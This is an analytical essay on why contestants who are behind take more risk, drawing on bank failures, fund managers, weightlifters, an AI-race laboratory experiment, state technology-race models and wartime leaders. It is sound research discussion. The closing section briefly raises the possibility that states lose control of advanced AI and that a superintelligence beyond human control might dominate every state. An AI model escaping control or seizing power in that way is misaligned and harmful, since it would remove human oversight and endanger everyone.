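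Propping up a share price can help both a gambler, who needs the bank to stay open until its luck changes, and a looter, who needs time to take money out. Such concealment is therefore weak evidence for either motive. Signs that insiders were moving their wealth out of the bank would suggest looting, while signs that they were putting more in would suggest gambling. Baldursson and Portes leaned towards gambling partly because they believed much of the owners' wealth was still tied up in the banks.

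### The shield without the losses

Studies of distressed banks cannot separate the effect of being behind from the effect of being protected from losses. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2018), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, a setting in which only the protection varied.

Shares in national banks then carried double liability. If a bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and have to pay up to the same amount again. Bank presidents, who ran the banks from day to day, typically owned 10–20% of the shares and so had a lot to lose.

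How much a banker could lose also depended on when he had married. Under the older law, a wife's property became her husband's, and the authorities could claim it if his bank failed. In the 1840s, New England states began to let newly married women keep their own property, which protected it from claims on their husbands.

Koudijs and colleagues give the example of a banker with $100 who marries a woman with $100 and invests $75 in his bank. If the bank failed, a couple married under the old law could have to pay another $75, while a couple married under the new law would have to pay at most $25, because the husband had only that much left in his own name.

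The researchers compared presidents with and without this protection, controlling for where they lived, their age and their age at marriage. Banks with protected presidents held $7 to $10 more in loans and securities for every $100 of capital. Individual banks also grew relative to their capital when a protected president replaced an unprotected one. The effect appeared only where the wife owned a large enough share of the couple's property, as expected if the law caused it.

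Protected presidents were also more likely to evergreen bad loans and to break lending rules. Their banks lost more capital and deposits in the depression that followed the financial panic of 1873. Limited liability seems to have increased risk-taking even though deposits were uninsured and depositors had every reason to watch the banks closely.

The extra risk brought no visible benefit to local industry. Koudijs and colleagues examined about 1,000 manufacturing firms and found that those in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam power. It made no difference whether protected or unprotected presidents managed that capital.

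This is better evidence about liability than the studies of distressed banks, because a president's wedding date was unrelated to how close the bank was to failure. For the same reason, it does not show that losing makes bankers reckless. Most of these presidents ran banks that were not failing, so their behaviour is closer to ordinary risk-shifting than to gambling for resurrection. The change in liability was also limited, since even protected presidents could lose their investment and anything else they owned themselves.

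### Closing banks early

Supervisors close failing banks early so that the banks' owners have less time to gamble and the insurer's losses stop growing. Early closure can also end zombie lending and stop insolvent banks from bidding deposits away from sound ones.

The 1991 law seemed to work at first. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks raised their capital ratios, relative to other banks, by over 50% more after the law than before it. But the improvement did not last into the second period, even though the law still applied, and they could not explain why.

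Correia and colleagues have stronger evidence, because the supervisors in their study were assigned almost at random. Some American banks alternate between federal and state examiners, so which one a bank had early in the 2008 crisis depended largely on the rotation schedule. Federal examiners tend to give lower ratings to banks in the same condition. The initial assignment continued to matter because examiners became so busy that they concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled.

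Banks that happened to get stricter supervision reported more losses and paid out less in dividends. Their chance of failing during the crisis was 3.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 3.4%. In other words, stricter supervisors closed banks that others would have left open. They also closed banks about a year sooner.

These earlier closures cost the insurer less. The average failure costs it about 23% of the bank's assets, and Correia and colleagues report losses around 9% lower, relative to assets, at banks under stricter supervision. The losses may have been lower because these banks had less time to gamble. But the banks had also kept more of their earnings, they may have been healthier when they closed, and buyers may have had better information about them. The experiment shows that earlier closure saves money, but not how much of the saving comes from preventing gambles.

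Banks under stricter supervision also lent less during the crisis in every category, including business loans, which had lower default rates. They employed fewer people and ran fewer branches. Correia and colleagues conclude that some temporary leniency can be worthwhile in a crisis if it keeps banks lending. The effect on lending may depend on timing, since they cite a study by Granja and Leuz in which supervision led thrifts to correct poor management and then lend more.

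In a revised summary of their paper, Correia and colleagues explain that supervisors usually decide to close a bank because of its reported equity, which falls partly because supervisors make the bank recognise losses. A rule that requires closure at a fixed capital ratio will therefore take effect late if nobody has examined the loans.

Supervisors may have their own reasons to wait. In Iceland, most of the banks' owners were domestic and most of their lenders were foreign, so foreigners would bear much of the cost of a failed gamble. Baldursson and Portes suggest that this may have led the Icelandic authorities to take part indirectly in the gamble. In April 2008, the governor of the Bank of England wrote to his Icelandic counterpart, urging him to shrink Iceland's banking system quickly and offering to help. Iceland's central bank did not pursue the suggestion, and nobody passed it on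 to the prime minister.

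## Do trailing contestants take more risk?

Contestants who are behind sometimes take more risk than those ahead of them, but less reliably than the tournament model predicts. Researchers have looked for the pattern among mutual fund managers, weightlifters and professional teams, and in laboratory contests. The results depend on how much contestants would lose by failing and on whether they could still win the prize.

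### Fund managers at mid-year

A mutual fund pools investors' money and pays a manager to invest it. Investors put much of their new money into the funds that did best over the past year, and managers' pay tends to rise with the size of their funds. The payoff is therefore convex, because finishing near the top brings a large reward, while finishing last lowers pay little more than finishing somewhat below average. The manager is also partly protected because the fund's losses fall on its investors.

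A manager who is behind in June should therefore take more risk in the second half of the year. Brown, Harlow and Starks tested this in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996) on 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year raised their volatility more than funds that were winning.

However, the difference between losers and winners disappeared when Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, measured volatility with daily returns instead of monthly ones. Half a year contains only six monthly returns, so an estimate based on them is rough. It is also biased if a fund's returns on successive days are related, because a run of good or bad days makes monthly returns swing more than independent daily movements would. Busse, whose data covered 1985 to 1995, attributed the earlier result to this bias.

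Chen and colleagues also used daily data and found that both leading and trailing funds became more cautious. Compared with funds in the middle of the ranking, those leading at the end of June cut their annual volatility by 0.421 percentage points, and those trailing cut it by 0.337 points. The leaders' caution fitted the researchers' tournament model, but the trailing funds' caution surprised the researchers. Trailing funds took slightly more risk than leading funds on this measure, but only because the leaders had cut back further.

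### When a bad year costs the manager a job

*Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking* (Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele, 2008) offered an explanation for the conflicting results. Fund managers who perform badly are more likely to lose their jobs when the stock market has fallen. Fund companies then close weak funds, and dismissed managers have trouble finding another job. Funds also attract less new money in a falling market, so a top finish is worth less. Trailing managers should therefore take more risk than leaders in rising markets and less in falling ones.

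Kempf and colleagues examined 18,924 yearly observations of American share funds from 1980 to 2003. They estimated the risk each fund's manager intended to take in the second half of the year from the first-half volatility of the shares the fund held. This separates a manager's decision to buy riskier shares from a general rise in market volatility, which would affect the fund even if the manager did nothing.

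The results fitted the prediction. In years when the market was up at mid-year, the losers raised their intended risk more than the winners did. When it was down, the best-ranked managers raised theirs by about 10.5% more than the worst-ranked. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 17 of the 24 years, and in the opposite direction in only one. When the researchers pooled all the years, rank had practically no effect, because the two tendencies cancelled out.

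This may also explain why Brown and colleagues found no difference between losers and winners for 1980–1985 but a clear one for 1986–1991. Kempf and colleagues classify the market as down at mid-year in two of the first six years and none of the last six.

So being behind was not enough to make managers take more risk. A falling market both raises the chance of dismissal and shrinks the reward for catching up, and Kempf and colleagues did not vary one while holding the other fixed. It is therefore hard to tell whether managers played safe in the bad years because they feared losing their jobs or because they had little to gain.

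### Weightlifters

Weightlifting allows a more direct measure of risk, because athletes announce the weight they will attempt. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two types of lift, and the final score is the sum of their best successful attempt at each. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail.

In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. They compared the same athlete at different stages of the same competition, so differences in ability between athletes cannot explain their results.

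Athletes announced heavier weights when they were behind, and the effect peaked at sixth place. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than when in first, which is half the average increase from one attempt to the next. That estimate accounts for the influence of earlier attempts on rank; a simpler comparison gives about 0.9 kg. The effect shrank below sixth place, and athletes below seventeenth took no more risk than the leader.

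Athletes seem to have been responding to the prizes. The two largest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place and between third and fourth, where an athlete drops out of the medals. Athletes also announced 1.2 kg more when the rival just above them was close and the one just below was far behind, and 1.2 kg less when the rival above was far ahead and the one below was close.

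Leaders may have had another reason to choose lighter weights. At a given weight, an athlete was at least 10% more likely to succeed when ranked sixth than when ranked first, and Genakos and Pagliero suspect that pressure harms performance at the top. A leader who expects to fail more often should attempt a lighter weight. But the chance of success kept improving further down the ranking. If pressure were the only influence, athletes would have announced heavier weights the further they ranked below sixth place, but they announced lighter ones.

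Whether these were bad gambles is less clear. On average, each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points. An athlete with a 50% chance of lifting 125 kg would therefore have about a 47.8% chance of lifting 126.8 kg. If they have not yet made a successful lift of that type, the heavier weight lowers their average result from 62.5 kg to 60.7 kg. If they have already lifted 122 kg, they keep that result even if they fail, and the heavier weight raises their average improvement from 1.5 kg to 2.3 kg. In the second case, the athlete would be right to choose the heavier weight even if prizes rose in proportion to weight.

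The study is still good evidence about how rank affects risk-taking, because athletes have the same protection at every rank. They keep their earlier successful lifts if a later one fails, and no outsider bears the loss. A difference in protection therefore cannot easily explain why the same athlete takes more risk in sixth place than in first.

Other contests do not always show the pattern. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* studied professional teams in a two-stage contest and found no support for the prediction that those behind take more risk in the final stage. In a laboratory experiment, Nieken and Sliwka had pairs of participants choose between a safe and a risky strategy, and most participants behaved much as the researchers' model predicted. Because the model predicts different choices in different conditions, the experiment supports tournament theory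 but not a general rule that trailing contestants take more risk.

### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's past choices and progress.

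The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length was nine rounds. The player with the most steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. Players also earned a small amount each round:

| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe increased a player's risk of a setback at the end of the race that would wipe out all their earnings from it. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds would face a 20% risk.

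Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices by 338 participants, leaving out the first round because nobody was yet ahead. The maximum risk made surprisingly little difference:

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers preregistered two main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected participants' general attitude to risk, measured with a separate set of gambles, to predict their choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. The researchers added the 10% version later, after seeing that participants were not behaving as the original model predicted.

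The finding about falling behind came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not committed in advance to testing. Such patterns are more likely to be flukes, because researchers who check many possible patterns are likely to find some by chance.

### How strong is the effect of rank?

Fernández Domingos and Han estimated how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with a player's lead. A negative coefficient means that players chose Unsafe less often the further ahead they were, and therefore more often the further behind. They ran the analysis with and without an adjustment for the player's first-round choice. Adding up their published coefficients gives the effect of one extra step of lead after each combination of previous choices:

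| Choices in the previous round | Adjusted for first choice | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | −0.238 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −0.037 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +0.210 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | +0.249 |

The main evidence that falling behind encourages unsafe choices is in the first row. With a coefficient of −0.296, one step of lead would lower a 58% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 51%. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if rank had no effect, is 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Without the adjustment, the p-value is 0.113, so the effect is not statistically significant.

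After a player's own Unsafe choice, the sign changes, and players further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Simpler versions of the analysis assume that rank has the same effect after every combination of choices. Their coefficients are +0.106 and +0.065, so being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play overall, but neither is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Leaders and laggards are hard to compare, partly because players got ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals, so leaders had already taken more risk. Adjusting for players' first choice removes only some of this difference, because their habits also show in later rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their results are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next.

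A rival's last choice predicted behaviour better than rank did. In the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. This suggests that players were matching each other, which can happen whoever is ahead. But in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for differences between pairs, the effects of rank and the rival's last choice were not quite statistically significant. The best predictor in that analysis was a player's own last choice, and players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again.

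### A setback that only winners suffer

The rules also make the effect of rank hard to interpret. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the instructions told participants so. A loser could therefore choose Unsafe in every round and keep all the money from those rounds.

Unsafe paid 1.4 units more per round than Safe, whatever the rival did. A player who was certain to lose could collect that 1.4 at no risk. A player who was certain to win would collect it too, but in a nine-round race each extra Unsafe choice added a ninth of the maximum to the risk of a setback. If the winner expected to earn about 110 in total, the cost of that extra risk was:

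| Maximum risk | Cost to a certain winner | Cost to a certain loser |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 7.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 11 | 0 |

With a maximum of 60% or 90%, a participant who is certain to win should choose Safe, and one who is certain to lose should choose Unsafe. The loser's reason for choosing Unsafe does not depend on any hope of catching up. Most participants were not certain of winning or losing, but the further behind they fell, the less likely they were to face the setback.

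Staying behind could even be the better plan. When the maximum risk is 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe tie, and each expects to earn only 6.8 in a nine-round race. If one of them chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterwards, that player finishes half a step behind, avoids the setback and keeps 16.6. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that deliberately staying behind is safer than winning when the risk is high enough.

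Falling behind in the experiment increased both the need to catch up and the protection from loss, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The protection is also unusual. It resembles the assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* that only the winning team's carelessness matters, and it leaves out accidents that a trailing competitor could cause or that would hurt other people.

The existing data could provide a rough check. The shield was worth little when the maximum risk was 10% and a great deal when the maximum was 90%, so if the shield drove the result, rank should have a much stronger effect in the 90% version. The published regressions do not allow the effect of rank to differ between versions.

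### Just behind or far behind?

The clearest evidence comes from the weightlifting study, in which athletes a few places outside the medals took the most risk and those near the bottom took no more than the leader. This fits a tournament in which extra risk helps only contestants who still have some chance of winning. It also fits the discouragement effect, although these athletes were choosing how much risk to take, not whether to quit.

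A weightlifter near the bottom may have no useful gamble, because they cannot lift any weight that would win a medal, but a fund manager can usually find riskier shares. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* found that in a large sample of fund managers, those far ahead of their peers and those far behind were the most likely to increase their risk, a roughly U-shaped pattern. Managers far ahead had little reason to fear dismissal. Those far behind were more likely to be fired, and perhaps some thought caution would no longer save their jobs.

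Kempf and colleagues accept that a manager with an extremely bad first half might gamble for resurrection in this way. They think it would appeal mainly to managers who ignore their later careers, since a catastrophic result could keep a manager from ever finding another job in the industry. The U-shaped pattern also conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding that trailing funds cut their risk relative to funds in the middle.

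Fernández Domingos and Han thought that some participants in the AI race became more likely to choose Unsafe once they had fallen far enough behind, but they did not test for such a threshold. The evidence so far better supports the view that risk-taking peaks among contestants who are behind but still within reach of a prize. Fund managers who expect to be dismissed anyway may be an exception.

### Separating rank from the shield

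A better experiment would assign both rank and protection at random. Each participant would play one final round against a computer that always moves forward 1 step. Participants would start half a step ahead or behind at random, so their rank would not reflect their earlier choices, and they would have no human rival to copy.

The participant can move 1 step safely or take an even chance of moving 0 or 2 steps. The risky move is no faster on average, and it carries a 60% chance of losing 100 units that the participant already owns, whether or not they win. Half the participants, chosen at random, get a full refund if they lose the units.

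A trailing participant who plays safe is certain to lose, so with a prize of 100, the risky move raises their expected winnings by 50. The move costs 60 on average without the refund, so someone who cares only about average earnings should take it with the refund and refuse it without. A participant who is ahead should refuse it in both cases, because it would turn a certain win into an even chance.

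If trailing participants gambled as often without the refund as with it, being behind would be enough to make them reckless. If leaders with a refund also gambled, that would suggest that the refund encourages risk-taking even when gambling lowers a player's chance of winning. Raising the prize to 150 would test whether a large enough prize can get trailing participants to gamble without the refund, since the gamble would then be worth 75 to them and still cost 60.

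The same design could compare small gaps with large ones. A participant three steps behind cannot win by moving two steps, so the researchers could offer a one-in-ten chance of moving ten steps, with no progress otherwise, which also averages one step. If those participants still played safe when they had a refund, they had probably given up, since the gamble could save them and the refund would cover its cost.

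## When does a lagging state cut safety?

Researchers can't randomly assign states to first or second place, so the argument about them rests mostly on models and history. The preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states racing to deploy a technology that could harm them both. In the model, a lagging state cuts safety if it is hostile enough to its rival and its technology is good enough to give it a chance of winning; otherwise it waits.

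### Deploying what you barely understand

In the model, each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and each knows the other's level. In every period, both decide at the same time whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys also chooses how powerful a version to use, up to its level of knowledge. Before the next period, each state below level 3 has the same chance of moving up a level.

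A more powerful version of the technology is more likely to win the race, but a state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge is also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 2 can hold back and use a level-1 version, which it understands fairly well. A state at level 1 is at the limit of its knowledge with that same version, so the laggard runs a higher risk than the leader when both use it. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any risk of disaster.

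A deployment below level 3 can win the race, cause a disaster, or fail harmlessly and let the race continue. If both states deploy, the more powerful version takes effect first, and a coin toss decides the order if they are equal. Stafford and colleagues have in mind weapons such as autonomous drone swarms, and disasters such as an accidental nuclear war.

The payoffs at the end are

winning = 0,

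losing = −e,

shared disaster = −1,

where e is enmity. It is always between 0 and 1 in this model, so even bitter rivals would rather lose than suffer the disaster. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon, whereas Russia might.

### The laggard's decision

Solving the full model means working backwards through the race, but a simplified rule comes close to the laggard's decision. Suppose the laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses as before. The two choices are worth

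wait = −e,

deploy = −d − (1 − w − d) × e.

Deploying is better when

e × (w + d) > d.

The laggard deploys when enmity times the chance that its attempt ends the race is greater than the risk of disaster. That chance is w + d because an attempt can end the race either by winning it or by causing a disaster. The same rule applies if the laggard can keep trying at the same odds.

In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries an 11% risk of disaster. Suppose each attempt has a 14% chance of ending the race, which leaves a 3% chance that the laggard wins. With an enmity of 0.9, the laggard deploys because 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126, which is more than the 0.11 risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.7, the product is 0.098, so the laggard waits.

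A lagging state can gain from an attempt that is nearly four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win, because it would otherwise lose anyway. At an enmity of 0.9, a win is 0.9 better for it than defeat, while a disaster is only 0.1 worse. With a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster, the attempt has an expected gain of 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027 and an expected loss of 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.011.

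The leader would have won if the laggard had waited, so the leader loses 0.11 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.137 on average from the attempt, while the laggard gains only 0.016. This is gambling for resurrection, even though the laggard has no limited liability and suffers the disaster in full. The laggard gambles because defeat would already take away most of what it could lose in a disaster, whereas the owners of the insolvent bank gambled because an insurer would cover the loss.

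The rule is only approximate because a laggard that waits may still catch up, or the leader may cause a disaster. In another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and an attempt with level-1 technology has a 50% chance of ending the race. Under the simplified rule, the laggard should deploy if the risk of disaster is below 15%. In the full model, the threshold is about 17%, partly because waiting does not protect the laggard from a disaster caused by the leader.

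### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

Stafford and colleagues compare a race in which one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1 with a race in which both are at level 2. Their Proposition 2 depends on the product from the simplified rule, enmity times the chance that an attempt with level-1 technology ends the race. It has three cases:

- If the product is no more than twice the risk of deploying a version the state understands fairly well, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk of disaster.
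- If it is higher than that but below a further threshold, the tie is more dangerous than the gap. The laggard waits while it is behind, but both states deploy once they are level.
- If it is above the further threshold, the gap is more dangerous, because the laggard deploys technology it barely understands.

The "twice" in the first case is there because a tied state that waits will lose half the time, so waiting lowers its expected payoff by half its enmity.

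Stafford and colleagues proved the proposition for cases in which the fairly well understood version has a low enough risk, the barely understood version has an intermediate risk, and knowledge advances either slowly enough or quickly enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they found the same pattern in numerical calculations over a wider range. When there are several equilibria, they use the one with the least risk, so their results describe rivals who manage to coordinate on it.

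Their main example sets the risk of disaster at 1% for the fairly well understood version and 11% for the barely understood one. A level-2 version has a 25% chance of ending the race, and a state has a 1% chance of moving up a level in each period. If an attempt with level-1 technology has a 14% chance of ending the race, solving the model gives these overall probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | What the laggard does | Risk with a gap | Risk with a tie |
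|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Waits, and so does the leader | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.7 | Waits, but the leader deploys | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Deploys, and so does the leader | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.7, closing the gap barely changes the risk, because the leader was already taking about as much risk as two tied states would. At 0.9, closing it cuts the risk from 41% to 6.8%. A laggard that catches up can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% risk of disaster instead of 11%, so it no longer has to choose between losing and deploying one it barely understands.

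A hostile laggard will cut safety only if doing so gives it a high enough chance of ending the race. If an attempt had only a 12% chance of ending the race, with the same 11% risk of disaster, a laggard with an enmity of 0.9 would wait, because 0.9 times 0.12 is 0.108, which is less than 0.11. Stafford and colleagues compare the racers to runners near a finishing line. Runners far behind give up, and runners who are level are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught. A runner slightly behind knows that cutting the corner is the only way to win.

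The leader may also add to the danger by deploying a riskier version to win before the laggard causes a disaster. This motive disappears if an accident harms only the state responsible, but the main results still hold. As an example of such private risk, Stafford and colleagues cite the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

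The results depend on the laggard being able to cause a disaster before it catches up. They would not hold if only the most advanced capability were dangerous, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Stafford and colleagues also keep the rate of learning fixed and leave out the cost of competing, so their laggard can wait but never has to decide whether staying in the race is worth the cost.

### Closing or widening the gap

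If a hostile laggard is capable enough to deploy, other countries could reduce the risk by helping it catch up, so that it could compete with technology it understands. They could also reduce the risk by helping the leader pull further ahead, so that the laggard would have too little chance of winning to bother.

Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice. It may be better to reduce enmity by building institutions that encourage trust, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying. In their model, reducing enmity never raises the risk, whereas changing the gap can raise or lower it. They recommend using the model to identify dangerous moments and then considering every available policy.

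Helping a laggard may also make it more dangerous for a time. A state too weak to deploy anything useful may wait, then start to take risks as its technology improves, and become cautious again only once it has nearly caught up. If the helping country stopped halfway, the race could be more dangerous than it was before the help began.

Safety research can have a similar effect. In the example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard can wait in equilibrium when deploying the most powerful version its knowledge allows carries a risk of about 17% to 20%. If researchers reduce that risk from 18% to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful versions throughout the race, and the overall risk of disaster rises. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Further improvements reduce the overall risk, because both states are already deploying their riskiest versions.

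This is a reason to time safety research carefully rather than abandon it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or first make a less powerful version safe so that states will use it instead. Small safety improvements are more likely to help between very hostile rivals, because they may already be willing to deploy their most dangerous weapons.

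### When rivals learn how far apart they are

States in this model always know who is ahead, but real weapons programmes are often secret. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model in *Racing to the Precipice* to examine what states do when they know more or less about each other. Each state's performance is still its capability minus its safety, but the better performer no longer wins for certain. Its chance is

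1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in performance)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m = 1 and an 88% chance when m = 10.

When rivals discover each other's capabilities, there are two opposite effects. If they learn that they are far apart, they compete less. If they learn that they are close, they may cut safety drastically to gain a small advantage. In the basic version, only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster. With m = 10 and an enmity of 1, the states' payoffs lead to these choices:

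| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Laggard's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 20% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 11% | 18% |

The laggard becomes more reckless as the gap grows, but the race becomes much safer because the leader has room to be more careful and usually wins. When the gap is 1, the laggard wins about one race in nine but accounts for slightly more than half of the remaining risk.

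Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities can be more dangerous than private knowledge only in a highly decisive race. In less decisive races, the benefit of discovering large gaps outweighs the harm of discovering small ones. But public knowledge was never riskier in the two-team figures from *Racing to the Precipice*, even though the race there is fully decisive, with the highest score always winning.

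They also found that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner. A losing state's precautions then protect its rival as well as itself, so it has less reason to take them. Stafford and colleagues' laggard has this influence because it can cause a disaster without winning. So learning that a rival is far behind is less reassuring if the rival can deploy something dangerous of its own.

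A state may also cut safety because it wrongly believes that it is behind or that its rival is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose leaders did not know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Better intelligence would have removed one reason for haste. But Stafford and colleagues warn that if states could no longer keep secrets, incapable laggards could copy enough to become capable ones, and a state with a temporary lead might hurry to use that lead.

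### Leaders who expect to fall anyway

The analysis so far has treated each state as one person, but a few officials make the decisions, and defeat may hurt them more than it hurts their country. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) applies the banking idea to heads of state who intervene abroad and know more about the conflict than the people they represent. Voters cannot easily tell a bad decision from bad luck, so trying to hold leaders to account can give some leaders a reason to take risks.

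A leader can have this incentive even without secret information. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) assume that everybody knows how the war is going and that leaders care only about staying in office. Suppose a leader needs the support of a majority of 201 people. The result of the war is a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is best for the leader's country, and each person backs the leader with a probability equal to that number.

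If the leader settles for a result of 0.45, they have about an 8% chance of keeping office. An even chance of 0.55 or 0.25 is worse for the country on average, but it raises the leader's chance to about 46%. A leader who can settle for 0.55 has a 92% chance, and would be much less likely to keep office if they took an even chance of 0.7 or 0.4. A losing leader can therefore gamble when a winning leader with the same attitude to risk would settle.

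Once a poor settlement is enough to remove a leader from office, a heavier defeat does the leader no further harm, although soldiers and civilians suffer from it. Goemans and Fey apply this argument to Germany in the winter of 1916–17. The German government began unrestricted submarine warfare, attacking merchant ships without warning, even though it knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. Goemans and Fey argue that the government was desperate for a peace good enough to keep it in power, and that Britain would not offer one.

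How bad a defeat must be before a leader has little more to lose depends on the political system. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population is shut out. He expected democracies to withdraw from losing wars to satisfy the public, and dictators to do so to keep enemies at home from overthrowing them. The leaders of mixed regimes risk exile, prison or death after even a moderate defeat, so they have little more to fear from a disastrous one. Wars in which a mixed regime was losing lasted longer and killed more people in battle on both sides.

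Responsibility for starting a war may matter too. In a doctoral dissertation on civil wars, Prorok argues that leaders whom others blame for the war expect worse punishment if it goes badly. If so, they would probably be slower to make concessions, and their wars would more often end in total defeat or major victory.

The argument does not apply to every losing leader. The Cato Institute's *Why Putin May Endure* points out that autocrats often keep power after terrible defeats. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, lost the 1967 war with Israel and was still in office when he died three years later. A leader who can survive a moderate defeat does not need a lucky victory, which fits Goemans's view that dictators can withdraw safely. Duck of Minerva's *Leader Comebacks* notes that former leaders in parliamentary democracies can return to office, and that their chances are strongly associated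 with the results of international conflicts. A prime minister who is about to fall may therefore still have a possible comeback to lose.

These differences suggest a remedy, which is to offer leaders a safe retirement. Debs and Goemans argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders concede more readily when the outcome has less effect on their time in office and when losing office brings less punishment. They report that their theory predicts which kinds of nondemocratic regime become involved in wars. Like future profits at a solvent bank, a safe retirement would be something the leader could keep by being cautious.

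In a technology race, a leader's fear of punishment would have the same effect as greater enmity between the rivals. Suppose the public thinks defeat would be half as bad as a disaster, while a leader who expects to go to prison thinks it would be 90% as bad. Multiplying these values by the earlier 14% chance of ending the race gives 7% for the public and 12.6% for the leader. Only the leader's figure exceeds the 11% risk of disaster, so the leader deploys when the public would prefer to wait.

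Wartime evidence only partly supports the idea that a lagging state will cut safety. A government that prolongs a losing war can leave others to suffer most of the harm, but its leaders would not survive human extinction. The comparison with war is therefore more convincing for a leaked pathogen or a stolen cyberweapon.

### Accepting catastrophe to avoid defeat

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggested that officials in an AI race might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control of the technology if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They compared this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". This is a conjecture about how officials would reason, drawn from an analogy.

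The simplified rule can show how hostile such officials would have to be. Suppose a state is certain to lose if it holds back. If it races, it has a 30% chance of winning and some risk of losing control, and it otherwise loses to its rival. With losing control valued at −1, the state would accept at most these risks:

| Enmity | Largest risk of losing control it would accept |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% |
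| 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% |

Officials could therefore accept a 10% risk of losing control if they thought that caution made defeat certain and that defeat was a quarter as bad as losing control. They would not have to prefer death to defeat.

The usual reply is that losing control of the AI would also be a defeat. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, a race increases the risk of great-power war and of losing control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a superintelligence beyond human control might dominate every state.

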